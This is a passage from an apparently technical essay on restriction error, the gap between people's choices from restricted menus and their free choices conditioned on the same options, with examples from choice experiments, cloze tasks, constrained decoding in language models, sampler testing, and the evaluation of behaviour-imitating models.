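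Seshadri and Ugander studied how the number of choices needed to detect any possible violation grows across a collection of menus. Let d be the total number of options on all the menus, counting an option once for each menu it appears on. They proved that any test with a low worst-case error rate needs a number of choices at least proportional to √d. The table omits the constant of proportionality, so its values show only how the required number grows.

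| Options | Number of menus | √d for every menu | √d for pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 71 | 9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3,200 | 19 |
| 50 | about 1 quadrillion | 170 million | 49 |

The bound for all menus grows exponentially because there are many ways to violate IIA. People might follow Luce's formula on every menu except one, and a test that is reliable in the worst case has to detect the violation whichever menu it occurs on. A test that includes no choices from one of the menus can do no better than chance in the worst case, because the only violation might be there.

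Researchers can avoid most of this data requirement by comparing the full menu with a single restricted menu S. If the full menu has 1,000 actions and S has ten, √d is only about 32. This is a lower limit, so a test that needs so few choices may not exist, but the number of possible menus is no longer an obstacle. If unrestricted choices rarely fall in S, the main difficulty is observing enough that do. The exponential bound becomes relevant again if researchers want assurance that restricting matches conditioning for every S.

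### Dropping options from the data

Many economists test IIA without offering anyone a smaller menu. The best-known method is a 1984 test by Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden. The analyst fits a logit model to choices from a full menu, using information such as prices, then removes one or more options and everyone who chose them, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should agree apart from sampling noise.

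Suppose soup and curry are close substitutes in the canteen, and their prices vary from day to day. A small price change then moves many customers from one to the other, so customers look very sensitive to price in the full data. When the analyst drops the curry buyers, most of the remaining choices are between less similar dishes, where price matters less. The estimated price sensitivity falls, and the test rejects IIA.

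This test can reveal a flaw in the logit model, but it doesn't measure the restriction error. Removing the people who chose curry leaves the conditioned distribution, because everyone still in the data chose from a menu that included curry. The restricted distribution depends on what the curry eaters choose when there is no curry, and the test includes no data on that.

If prices were fixed and nothing else were known about the customers, the test could not detect anything, because some set of weights always fits the sales from a single menu. Dropping the curry sales leaves the other dishes' weights unchanged, whether the curry eaters would switch to soup or salad or go home.

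The test is also an unreliable check of IIA. Seshadri and Ugander describe simulations in which this and similar tests often rejected IIA for data generated by a logit model, even with extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it for data generated by other models. Some researchers now advise against using these tests. A pass is therefore weak evidence even for the logit model, and no direct evidence of how people would choose from a restricted menu.

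### Options that hardly anyone chooses

None of the experiments that offered smaller menus included very rare options. McCausland and colleagues deliberately used popular options in several domains, such as the five top-selling musical artists and the five most common radio formats in Canada. Their population experiment recorded 33,344 choices in total. If all of these had been made from a full menu that included a set of actions people choose once in 100,000 occasions, people would have chosen from that set 0.3 times on average.

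Good predictions for common options can also hide large proportional errors for rare ones. If conditioning predicts that an answer will get 1% of choices and it gets 5%, the answer is five times as common as predicted. The prediction is still within 0.1, the standard that 95% of Clarke's predictions met. In the experiment by Wills and colleagues, the answers with the least support had the largest proportional errors.

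Their results give a rough idea of how much larger a restriction error might be if S were rare. When eight symbols in a picture supported one of the allowed answers and none supported the other, forbidding answer a displaced about a quarter of choices. If the people who would not have answered a gave the same answers either way, the displaced choices went to the unsupported answer about 35% of the time, compared with 5% for the other choices. If nearly all the choices had been displaced and split in the same way, the restriction error would have been about 0.30 instead of 0.07. But an answer that people give 3% of the time is still far more common than an action they take once in 100,000 occasions. People who would hardly ever choose from S may also differ even more from those who do.

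## Restricting one part of a longer action

In the experiments with syllables, lotteries and pizzas, people chose among whole options. Most real actions have several parts, such as the sentences of an email or the steps of a plan, and an experimenter can fix some and leave the rest free. This amounts to a subcube query on a person. How well it works depends mainly on whether the fixed parts come before or after the free ones.

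### Continuing what someone else began

The earlier parts of an action are easier to hold fixed than the later parts. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how people continue emails that begin "I was disappointed". Participants can read those words and then write the next sentence, as the emails' original writers did. If the next sentence depended only on the words already on the page, participants' continuations would have the same distribution as those of people who chose the opening themselves.

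But it also depends on who is writing and why. People who open an email that way usually have a reason to be disappointed, and the participants have to invent one.

Psychologists have long asked people to continue sentences they didn't start, which they call the cloze task. Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, compared such answers with real text. They took 300 four-word openings from a trillion words of web pages and collected continuations from 134 students. These are some of the results:

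| Opening | Next word | Share in web text | Share of students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key… | role | 94% | 42% |
| In the winter and… | spring | 66% | 40% |
| In the winter and… | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| The time needed to… | complete | 41% | 6.7% |
| After a cup of… | tea | 39% | 61% |

The total variation distance is at least as large as the gap for any single word, so it is at least 0.52 for "He played a key". Across all the openings, the two sets of log probabilities had a correlation of only 0.52, or 0.59 when Smith and Levy used books instead of web pages. The students' answers were more evenly spread than real continuations. They also favored familiar words and words associated with the opening, as "summer" is with "winter".

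Some of this gap arises because the students aren't the people who wrote the text on the web. The artificial task may add to the gap, but probably doesn't explain all of it. When 38 other students read sentences built from these openings, the cloze answers helped predict their reading speed even after Smith and Levy accounted for the web frequencies. The web frequencies didn't improve predictions that already used the cloze answers. The students' answers therefore seem to reflect real expectations about language, even where those expectations are wrong.

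A similar gap appears between people's answers and the predictions of language models trained on real text. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 openings with at least 100 answers each. When three-quarters of people gave the same word, a small open model called Pythia typically gave it a probability of about 25%. Conditioning the model on the words people had given did not remove the gap.

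Cloze data are also too coarse to measure how likely rare continuations are, as Nair and Oh (2026) discuss in *Clozing the Gap*. If one person in 1,000 would continue with a certain word, a sample of 100 people has about a 90% chance of missing it.

### Fixing the ending

Fixing a later part is harder, because the experimenter then wants to know what people would have done before it. Suppose 90% of customers who phone a company to complain begin politely and 10% begin by shouting. They hang up on the company in 1% of the calls they begin politely and 50% of those they begin by shouting.

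| Opening | Calls | Customer hangs up |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 900 | 9 |
| Shouting | 100 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 59 |

Of the 59 calls in which the customer hangs up, 50 began with shouting, so shouting's share conditional on this ending is 85%. If an experimenter instead lets customers begin as they like and restricts only the last step, by telling them to hang up, shouting's share stays at 10%, because the customers have already chosen how to begin. The restriction error is 0.75.

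If customers know about the restriction before they dial, they can choose between two whole calls, one polite and one with shouting, that both end with hanging up. If they obeyed Luce's axiom for whole calls, they would shout 85% of the time. But they might also open the call as usual and then hang up, which would leave the share who shout at 10%. Or half of the polite customers might start shouting so that hanging up makes sense, which would raise the share to 55%. Announcing the restriction makes the right answer possible but doesn't guarantee it, since most of these customers would never have hung up on anyone.

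The experimenter could instead describe a call in which the customer hung up and ask participants how it began. This measures what people believe about callers, and even participants with perfect knowledge might not give the right shares. If they all calculated that shouting had a probability of 85% and then named the more likely opening, 100% would say shouting. The shares would be right only if participants gave each answer with the probability they assigned to it. Harrison and colleagues note that people seem to behave this way in some settings, although they would be right more often if they always named the more likely answer.

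### Observing and intervening

Researchers who study causation distinguish observing an event from causing it. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but not if someone pushed the needle down by hand. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the probability of shouting given that the customer hangs up is P(shouting | hangs up), or 85%. If an experimenter makes the customer hang up, the probability is P(shouting | do(hangs up)), or 10%. The instruction replaces the customer's usual reasons for hanging up, so the ending is no longer evidence about the opening.

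The same distinction explains when fixing an earlier part of an action gives a different result from conditioning on it. Suppose the customers who shout are exactly the 10% who are furious. Furious customers hang up half the time and the others 1% of the time, however they begin. This produces the same table of calls. But if the experimenter asks a random sample of customers to begin by shouting, only 5.9% hang up (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1%), compared with 50% of those who shout of their own accord. If the shouting itself made people hang up, the experiment would give 50%, as conditioning does. Records of free calls would look the same in both cases.

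Fixing an earlier step therefore gives the same result as conditioning on it if nothing else, such as anger, affects both that step and the later ones. Fixing a later step with an instruction at the last moment gives a different result from conditioning on it, even without such a shared influence.

### The same distortion in language models

The jump from 10% to 85% does not depend on psychology, and language models show the same effect. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the output has to follow a strict format, such as a database query, developers often use software that masks every token that would make a valid output impossible. The software then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to add up to 1.

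At each step, masking is the same as conditioning on the next token being allowed, so the model's choices of single tokens satisfy Luce's axiom. The distribution over whole outputs still differs from the model's unrestricted distribution conditioned on the output being valid. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, in which a string is valid if it is 00000 or starts with 1. If the model picks each digit at random, conditioning gives each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the model starts with 0 half the time and then has to write four more zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.44.

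*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this format on Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time without masking but only 30% of the time with masking. With masking, it often started with 0, which left 00000 as the only allowed string.

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the output will be valid if the model writes that token and then continues without a mask. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives the conditioned distribution. For the phone calls, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for a polite opening and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for shouting, so shouting gets a probability of 85%. Park and colleagues call this chance of a valid finish "expected future grammaticality". *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) identifies the correction as a Doob h-transform, a standard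 tool for conditioning a random process on a later event.

Calculating the exact chance of a valid finish requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical. The simplest alternative, letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs, can be very slow. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) found that only 2 of 500 free outputs were valid when a model was asked for test files for a database program. Generating more masked outputs did not bring their distribution closer to the conditioned one. The paper's method repeatedly cuts a valid output at a random point, rewrites the rest under the mask, and accepts or rejects the new version based on each version's probability under the model and how likely the mask was to produce it. Its outputs converge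 to the conditioned distribution.

Özgü and colleagues instead use 1,000 unrestricted outputs to estimate the chance of a valid finish. Averaged over 14 formats, this brought the distribution four to five times closer to the conditioned one than masking did, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with little loss of speed.

An experimenter could correct people's choices in the same way, by estimating how often each opening leads to the ending of interest. This helps most when the opening is rare but the ending often follows it. If one email in 10,000 begins with a threat, and half of those go on to demand money, collecting 100 such demands would take about two million emails. Giving the threatening opening to 200 people would produce about as many demands, provided they continue it as real writers of threats would. They may well not, for the same reason that calm customers told to shout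 seldom hang up. If the ending is extremely rare after every opening, the correction saves little work, because estimating how often it follows each opening is as hard as measuring the original behavior.

### Gibbs Sampling with People

Experimenters can also fix every part but one, then move on to the next part. Gibbs sampling, a statistical method for drawing from a complicated distribution, uses the same idea. It starts from any combination of parts, redraws one part from its distribution given the others, then does the same for the next part and keeps cycling through them. Under mild conditions, the combinations it produces eventually follow the distribution over whole combinations (the joint distribution).

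In Gibbs Sampling with People, participants do the redrawing by moving a slider. Harrison and colleagues started each chain in their color experiment from a random color. One participant adjusted its hue, saturation or lightness to match a word, the next adjusted another feature of the result, and so on for 30 steps. They ran five chains for each of eight words.

The method assumes that choices along each slider follow Luce's formula. If they do, the chain eventually visits each color z with a frequency proportional to e^(γℓ(z)), where ℓ(z) is the color's fixed value and γ is larger when there is less noise.

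Harrison and colleagues compared the slider with the older method, in which people repeatedly choose between two colors. 422 people produced colors, and 322 others rated how well they matched the words. The slider reached good matches faster, and its colors got higher ratings. A separate group rated 4,000 random colors, which showed how well colors across the whole range fitted each word. Judged against these ratings, the older method's colors clustered in the wrong places, such as red for "grass" and blue for "lemon".

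If the assumption held for both methods with the same amount of noise, both would eventually sample the same colors. Harrison and colleagues attribute the difference to the older method being slow, which is plausible after only 30 steps. But people's choices between two colors may also differ from their choices along a whole slider. A more direct test would let other participants set all three features at once and compare the resulting colors.

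Harrison and colleagues list several ways the assumption could fail, most of which also occur with ordinary menus. Neighboring slider positions look alike, so their noise is probably correlated, as it is for similar buses. People may not try every position. Colors they saw earlier may also change how they judge the current one, though using a different person for each step mostly avoids this.

#### Averaging people's answers

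In one version of the color experiment, ten people adjusted each slider and the next step started from their average. This produced the best-rated colors but changed the distribution. Averaging cancels out much of the noise, much like raising γ. If people's answers form a bell curve of constant width, averaging ten of them amounts to raising every probability to the tenth power and rescaling. A color that was half as likely as the most popular one becomes 1/1,024 as likely as it.

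That is useful for finding a typical lavender, which was the aim, but it would badly distort a study of rare behavior. Averages can also produce answers that nobody gave. If half of people choose red for "Christmas" and half choose green, the average hue is yellow. Harrison and colleagues also tried passing on the most popular region of the slider instead of the mean. This avoids the yellow average but still suppresses rare answers.

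### Answers that fit no single distribution

When people answer separate questions about separate parts, their answers may not fit together. Suppose a canteen offers curry or a sandwich with tea or water. An experimenter fixes one part of the lunch, asks a new group of people to choose the other, and gets these results:

| Fixed part | Choices for the other part |
|---|---|
| Curry | 80% tea, 20% water |
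| Sandwich | 50% tea, 50% water |
| Tea | 50% curry, 50% sandwich |
| Water | 50% curry, 50% sandwich |

According to the first two rows, the odds of tea against water are four times as high with curry as with a sandwich. According to the last two, the drink makes no difference to the choice of dish. No distribution over the four possible lunches has both properties, because in any such distribution both comparisons must give the same number:

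[P(curry, tea) × P(sandwich, water)] / [P(curry, water) × P(sandwich, tea)].

This gives a simple check for any two dishes and two drinks. With 100 people in each of the four groups, an experimenter would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a mismatch as large as this one. *Conditionally Specified Distributions* (Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia, 2001) gives the general rule for two parts, x and y, with finitely many values. The answers fit a joint distribution if and only if P(x | y) and P(y | x) are zero for the same combinations and, wherever they are positive, their ratio is a function of x times a function of y.

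Mismatches are possible because the questions produce more numbers than a joint distribution needs. Three numbers specify the shares of four lunches, but the table contains four independent percentages. With three parts and two options for each, a joint distribution needs seven numbers and the questions produce twelve. Asking only for continuations avoids this problem. The share who choose curry and the share who choose tea after each dish are three numbers that always fit exactly one joint distribution, though it may not describe free behavior.

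Young, Chen and You (2023) make the same point about language models in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*. Models that fill in blanks can produce probabilities that conflict in this way, unlike models that generate text from left to right. The researchers tested RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model, on 7,431 sets of four phrases, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Its probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 2.2 from those implied by its other answers.

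Gibbs sampling can settle even when the answers contain such contradictions. With the answers in the table, the share of lunches with curry and tea settles at 40% if the experimenter records lunches after each change of drink, but at 32.5% if they record them after each change of dish. *The Multiple Quantile Graphical Model* (2016) proves that if every answer has a positive probability, the process settles on a single distribution for any given order of the parts, but that this distribution depends on the order. *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026) points out that choosing the next part at random gives a single long-run distribution, whereas cycling through the parts generally does not, because the distribution keeps changing within each cycle. *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors* (2022) explains that even a stable result may be only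 a compromise between incompatible answers.

Real data never fit perfectly, so Arnold and colleagues also measure how far the answers are from fitting. They look for the joint distribution that comes closest to satisfying all the answers and record its largest error. Each error is the gap between a lunch's probability and the value that one of the answers implies for it. For the canteen, the closest distribution gives 36% to curry with tea, 14% to curry with water, 29% to a sandwich with tea and 21% to a sandwich with water. Its largest error is just under 0.04, so the error can be small even when the answers disagree a lot about how the parts go together.

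Another check compares answers about single parts with answers about whole actions. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4 for complete color codes and, separately, had it fill in one missing number at a time (Gibbs sampling). They then measured how far each set of colors was from the human results, on a scale from 0 to 1. For "strawberry", the distance was 0.80 for complete codes and 0.93 for Gibbs sampling, while for "eggshell" it was 0.98 and 0.87. Two samples from the same distribution should be about equally far from the human results, so the two methods probably sampled different distributions. However, each distance came from samples of only 500 colors spread over 1,800 categories, so some of the difference may be noise.

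Answers can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose each of the canteen's customers chooses a dish and a drink independently. Half of them choose curry 90% of the time and tea 90% of the time, while the other half choose each 10% of the time. When they order freely, 41% of lunches are curry with tea, 41% are a sandwich with water, and the other two combinations make up 9% each. But if the experimenter fixes the dish, a random customer chooses tea half the time, whatever the dish, because the dish no longer reflects the customer's tastes and people who like curry also tend to like tea. Likewise, if the experimenter fixes the drink, a random customer chooses curry half the time. These answers pass the check but imply that each of the four lunches makes up 25% of orders, which is a total variation distance of 0.32 from the distribution of free orders.

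Having each person complete a whole chain would solve this problem, because each chain would reflect one person's tastes and the experimenter could pool the chains. Harrison and colleagues had people adjust recordings to sound happy, sad or angry, and got much the same results whether one person completed each chain or a different person took each step. This may be because listeners agree more about what an angry voice sounds like than customers agree about what to have for lunch.

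## What restriction error does to a test of an imitator

Suppose a company trains an imitator on records of the canteen's customers and wants to test its predictions of how they steal lunch. A tester can take the imitator's probabilities for walking out with a tray and for hiding food under a napkin, and divide each by their sum. Real thefts are too rare to collect, so the tester asks volunteers to steal lunch by one method or the other and compares their choices with the imitator's conditioned probabilities.

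Let d be the distance the tester measures, between the imitator and the volunteers. The distance that matters, D, is between the imitator and real thieves. The restriction error, δ, is between real thieves and the volunteers. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route. D is therefore at most d + δ, and d is at most D + δ, so

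d − δ ≤ D ≤ d + δ.

In the version of the example where volunteers keep their usual preferences, 83% of real thefts are walkouts but only 11% of volunteers walk out, so δ is 0.72.

| Imitator | Walkouts as a share of its thefts | Measured distance, d | True distance, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 83% | 0.72 | 0 |
| Halfway between | 47% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Copies the volunteers | 11% | 0 | 0.72 |

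A tester who trusted the volunteers would fail the perfect imitator and pass the worst of the three. More volunteers would make d more precise but leave δ unchanged.

A tester who knows only an upper limit on δ has to accept measured distances up to a + δ to be sure of passing every imitator whose true distance is at most a. An imitator whose true distance is as large as a + 2δ may then pass too. If a = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the pass mark is 0.15, and an imitator with a true distance of 0.25 could pass.

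These bounds also allow large relative errors for the rarer actions within S. If an action makes up 1% of real choices from S and δ is 0.05, as many as 6% of volunteers might choose it. An imitator that copied them would make the action six times too likely, and a quantilizer could then magnify that error.

### How often people enter the set

Even a perfect match within S doesn't show that the imitator enters S at the right rate. If an imitator made every action in S a hundred times as likely and scaled down everything else to compensate, its conditioned distribution on S would stay the same. In the canteen, customers steal on about one visit in 9,100. An imitator that steals on one visit in 91 would do just as well in any test of how thieves divide between the two methods. But a quantilizer built on it that uses the top hundredth of actions could steal on every visit.

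A tester could try to compare a rare action with a common one through a chain of pairs. Suppose people choose the common action 100,000 times as often as the rare one. The tester finds four actions in between, so that people choose each action about ten times as often as the next, and offers volunteers each neighboring pair. Under Luce's axiom, multiplying the five odds gives 100,000 to 1.

If restricting the menu changes the odds, the errors multiply as well. If five links are each off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The tester would estimate odds of about 13,000 to 1 or 760,000 to 1, depending on the direction. If the errors went in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical factor would be about 2.5. But the errors could plausibly share a direction. For example, offering an unusual action may suggest that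 it is allowed, which would favor the more unusual action in every pair.

Using fewer links reduces this error but requires more data. The table shows how many choices it takes to estimate the overall odds to within about 10%, ignoring restriction error.

| Links | Odds at each link | Choices needed in total | Overall error if each link is off by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 to 1 | 10 million | 1.5 times |
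| 2 | 316 to 1 | 127,000 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 10 to 1 | 30,000 | 7.6 times |
| 10 | 3.2 to 1 | 55,000 | 58 times |

In the 1992 experiment with three gambles, a chain of only two links gave odds that were off by a factor of about 3.6. A tester can look for such errors by building a second chain between the same two actions. If the two results disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't rule out a bias that both chains share.

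### Programs that test random samplers

The closest existing practice is in software testing. Engineers often need random solutions to a Boolean formula, which is a set of conditions on true-or-false variables. They generate these solutions with programs called samplers, but many fast samplers don't guarantee that every solution is equally likely. Checking whether the solutions are equally likely using ordinary samples is impractical when a formula has 2^60 solutions, because it would take about a billion samples.

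Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, built a testing program called Barbarik that uses pairwise queries instead. It works as follows:

1. Barbarik draws one solution from the sampler under test and another from a slower sampler known to be uniform.
2. It writes a new formula that allows only these two solutions. Extra variables let each of them be completed in the same number of ways, and make it harder for the sampler to treat the new formula as a special case.
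3. It runs the sampler on the new formula many times and counts how often the first solution appears.
4. If that share is too far from one half, Barbarik rejects the sampler. Otherwise it tries another pair, and it accepts the sampler if every pair passes.

In step 1, a biased sampler tends to supply a solution that it overproduces, while the uniform sampler often supplies one that the biased sampler underproduces. On 101 formulas, Barbarik accepted UniGen2, a sampler with theoretical guarantees, every time, using about 1.7 million samples for each acceptance. It rejected two samplers with weaker guarantees every time, after no more than about 250 samples.

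*On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) introduced Barbarik2, which can also test samplers that are supposed to favor some solutions. Each solution has a known weight, and its probability should be proportional to that weight. Barbarik2 again takes one solution from the sampler under test and one from an ideal sampler, and writes a formula that allows only those two. It then checks whether the first appears more often than its weight justifies. If the first has twice the weight of the second, it should appear 67% of the time. With the settings in the paper's experiments, Barbarik2 rejects the sampler if the first appears more than about 73% of the time, and accepts it after 14 rounds without a violation.

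#### Subquery consistency

Both programs run the sampler on a narrowed formula to learn how it behaves on the original. This works if the sampler is "subquery consistent", Meel and colleagues' term for a sampler that returns the narrowed formula's two solutions with the same probabilities as on the original formula, conditioned on one of the two appearing. This is Luce's axiom for menus of two, applied to a program instead of a person. According to a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), such a sampler's mistakes on the original problem carry over unchanged to the narrower one.

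Only the guarantee that Barbarik2 rejects bad samplers depends on this assumption. Meel and colleagues count a sampler as close to ideal only if it is nearly right on every formula, including the narrowed one, so a good sampler passes with high probability whether or not it is subquery consistent. But a sampler could be badly biased on the original formula and nearly perfect on narrowed ones, and Barbarik2 would then accept it.

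Meel and colleagues state that no one knows how to test whether a sampler has this property. Their indirect evidence for it is that Barbarik2 rejected two samplers without guarantees, one on 68 of 72 formulas and the other on 62, which would have been unlikely if narrowing the formula had hidden their biases. They call this evidence weak, and it does not apply to samplers that pass.

Developers had used Barbarik's results to tune a fast sampler called CMSGen until it passed every test. In *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers*, Soos, Golia and colleagues (2022) suspected that CMSGen was still biased, so they changed how the narrowed formula was built. They attached a cryptographic puzzle to one of the two solutions and an easy puzzle to the other. A sampler that restarts when it gets stuck will then return the solution with the easy puzzle too often. With the cryptographic puzzle at its easiest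 setting, the new test accepted CMSGen on all 50 formulas. At the next three settings, it rejected CMSGen on 9, 31 and all 50. It accepted UniGen3, a sampler with guarantees, at every setting.

So the same sampler could pass or fail depending on how the tester imposed the restriction. The rejections prove that CMSGen is biased on formulas with puzzles attached, but they don't show how biased it is on the original formulas, because that inference again requires subquery consistency.

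An imitator's tester is in a worse position than a sampler's. An ideal sampler obeys Luce's axiom by definition, because the correct answer for each pair is the ratio of two fixed weights. The correct answers for an imitator have to come from people choosing from the narrowed menu. If those people are not subquery consistent, the tester can fail a perfect imitator as well as pass a bad one, so neither half of the guarantee holds.

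#### Rare solutions

Barbarik2 can need very many samples when some solutions have far more weight than others. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) presents Barbarik3, which first sorts solutions into groups whose correct probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. It uses ordinary samples to check how often the sampler's outputs fall in each group, and makes pairwise queries only within groups.

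The same division of labor would suit tests of imitators, because it avoids long chains from common actions to rare ones. But a tester would have almost no unrestricted observations of the rarest groups. This is acceptable for sampler testers because they are guaranteed to reject a sampler only if it is far from ideal overall. In the experiments with Barbarik2, "far" meant a total variation distance of at least 0.8. An imitator can give a rare harm much too high a probability and still be well below that distance.

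#### Conditioning without a menu

For some programs, a tester can avoid the assumption. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studies samplers that turn a random number between 0 and 1 into an output. For example, a program that simulates how many coin flips it takes to get heads might return 1 if the random number is below 0.5, 2 if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and so on. To condition on three flips or more, the tester edits the code so that the random number always falls between 0.75 and 1. The rest of the program is unchanged, so the results follow the conditioned distribution exactly. This is possible because the tester controls the source of randomness, which no experimenter can do with a person.

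### Asking the imitator

An imitator is a program, so the tester can often compute its conditioned distribution without showing it a menu. For a language model, the tester multiplies token probabilities to get the probability of each whole text in S, then divides by the total for all texts in S. This works even if S has a probability of one in a billion. If S contains too many texts to list, the tester can sample from the conditioned distribution with a corrected form of masked decoding. The hardest part may be deciding which texts describe the same action, since "left without paying" and "walked out with the tray" should count together.

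Language models also make it easy to condition on how an action begins, because a tester can supply the opening and let the model continue. Computer scientists call samplers with this property self-reducible. In *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers*, Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) use this property to estimate how far a sampler whose outputs have n binary parts is from a known distribution, to within ζ, with on the order of n²/ζ⁴ conditional samples. They doubt that an efficient tester could work for every sampler, including those without this property.

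The tester could instead list the options in a prompt and ask the model to pick one. This gives the model a restricted menu, and its answers may differ from its conditioned distribution, as people's do. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain that listing another option, unlike masking tokens, changes the prompt and therefore the score of every token. They had twelve models choose between investments and found that adding a third that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, so the effect mattered mainly when a model was close to indifferent.

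Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured such shifts in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, using about 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. In the main tests, Jev had to identify what a customer's message was about. They tracked the odds of the correct answer against the strongest wrong one in cases where both were plausible, and compared three systems.

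| System | Typical change in the odds when one option is added |
|---|---|
| Kev-4B, which scores each option separately | 1–3% |
| Jev | 1.2 to 1.7 times |
| A general language model with the options listed in its prompt | 2 to 3 times |

Even an option that took at most 0.1% of the probability changed Jev's odds by a factor of about 1.2. With 255 options on the list, the odds typically changed by a factor of nearly three. A factor of 1.7 moves the shares from 50:50 to 63:37, a restriction error of 0.13.

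When Rajput and colleagues scored options separately by asking Jev a yes-or-no question about each one, the effect of the other options almost disappeared, but Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. *Prism-1* (2026) proposes another way to make a model's choices satisfy Luce's axiom, and notes that removing only the effect of the options' order does not achieve this. But satisfying the axiom on every menu would be a flaw in an imitator, because people don't. When people's free and restricted choices differ, such a model could match one or the other, but not both.

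Some apparent menu effects in models come from mixing different cases. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) had language models judge answers written by other models, with either two or three answers to choose from. When the third answer came from a model closely related to one that wrote the first two, it tended to take votes from that related model's answer. The effect shrank when measured separately for each question, apparently because related models do well and badly on the same questions. Two of the judges still showed it.

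#### Forced and open answers

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents or measure values have met the same problem, and their results conflict. *GYROval* (2026) summarizes earlier studies of forced choice. One found that models' answers looked nearly random after correction for the order and labels of the options. Another found stronger cultural differences when models could answer freely, and a third found forced and free answers fairly consistent. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports notable differences between the same models' ratings on a five-point scale and their open answers. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), the results of simulated surveys also depended on how the researchers obtained the answers.

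The result also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews work that found that the option with the highest first-token probability often isn't the one the model chooses in its written answer, especially if the model is poor at following instructions. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to sentences with their answers when asked to choose between those sentences. Small models did badly when asked to choose, while larger Gemma 4 models did far better than their sentence probabilities suggested. Asking the larger models to choose revealed what they knew about language, but a test of what an imitator will do needs to measure the probabilities it uses when acting.

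The same is true of chained pairs. Zhu and colleagues also tried the older pairwise method, in which GPT-4 chose repeatedly between its current color and a new one. For "chocolate", the resulting colors were at a distance of 0.85 from the human ones, compared with 0.99 when GPT-4 named a color directly. The pairwise choices matched people better here, but they are poor evidence of what GPT-4 would produce if asked for a color.

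### Giving people and the imitator the same menu

A tester could show the imitator the same restricted menu as the volunteers. Restriction error then doesn't affect the comparison, so a clear mismatch shows that the imitator fails to predict how people choose from that menu. In Barbarik's terms, an imitator that matches people on every menu would pass, whether or not people obey Luce's axiom.

A pass says much less about free behavior. Suppose volunteers walk out 11% of the time and two imitators shown the same menu do so too. When the tester conditions their free behavior on theft, one walks out 83% of the time and the other 11%. Only the first is right about real thieves, but both pass. In general, the true distance can be as large as

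distance on the restricted menu + people's restriction error + the imitator's restriction error.

The tester can measure an imitator's restriction error, which is 0.72 for the first imitator and zero for the second. If an imitator were known to be accurate, its restriction error would also be an estimate of people's, but the tester doesn't yet know its accuracy on S, which the test is meant to establish.

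Testers might still trust an imitator somewhat more if it reproduces human menu effects on common actions, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 language models against a psychological theory in which context changes how much attention people pay to features such as price and quality. Context changed the models' choices much as it changes people's, but only a quarter of the combinations of model and context showed the predicted change in sensitivity to those features. A model that matches human choices for different reasons may fail to match them on menus unlike the ones tested. A language model may also have read about the classic experiments, so testers should invent new options, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) did when it tested simulated consumers for decoy and compromise effects.

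Other models predict menu effects explicitly. *DeepHalo* (2026) builds on an approach that splits an option's value into a base value, a term for each other option on the menu, and a term for each pair of other options. A decoy adds a positive term to its target's value, and a similar option adds a negative one. With 20 options, there are 380 terms for single options and 3,420 for pairs. A tester could try to estimate these terms from many menus and then correct the volunteers' choices. But the effect of a common action on a rare one shows up only when both are available and someone chooses the rare one, and the tester lacks those observations.

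### Measuring the error where both sides are observable

A tester can measure δ directly for common sets of actions, but it is likely to be larger for rare sets, because restricting people to a rare set displaces nearly everyone from the action they would have chosen freely. If S gets 40% of free choices and δ is 0.06, the choices of the displaced 60% are at a distance of 0.06/0.6, or 0.1, from the conditioned distribution. A rare set whose displaced choices were at the same distance would have an error of about 0.1. Measuring more common sets doesn't put a limit on the error for rare ones. If the largest error among 20 common sets is 0.1, a further set drawn from the same pool has only a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it, but that figure doesn't apply to rare sets, which are not drawn from that pool.

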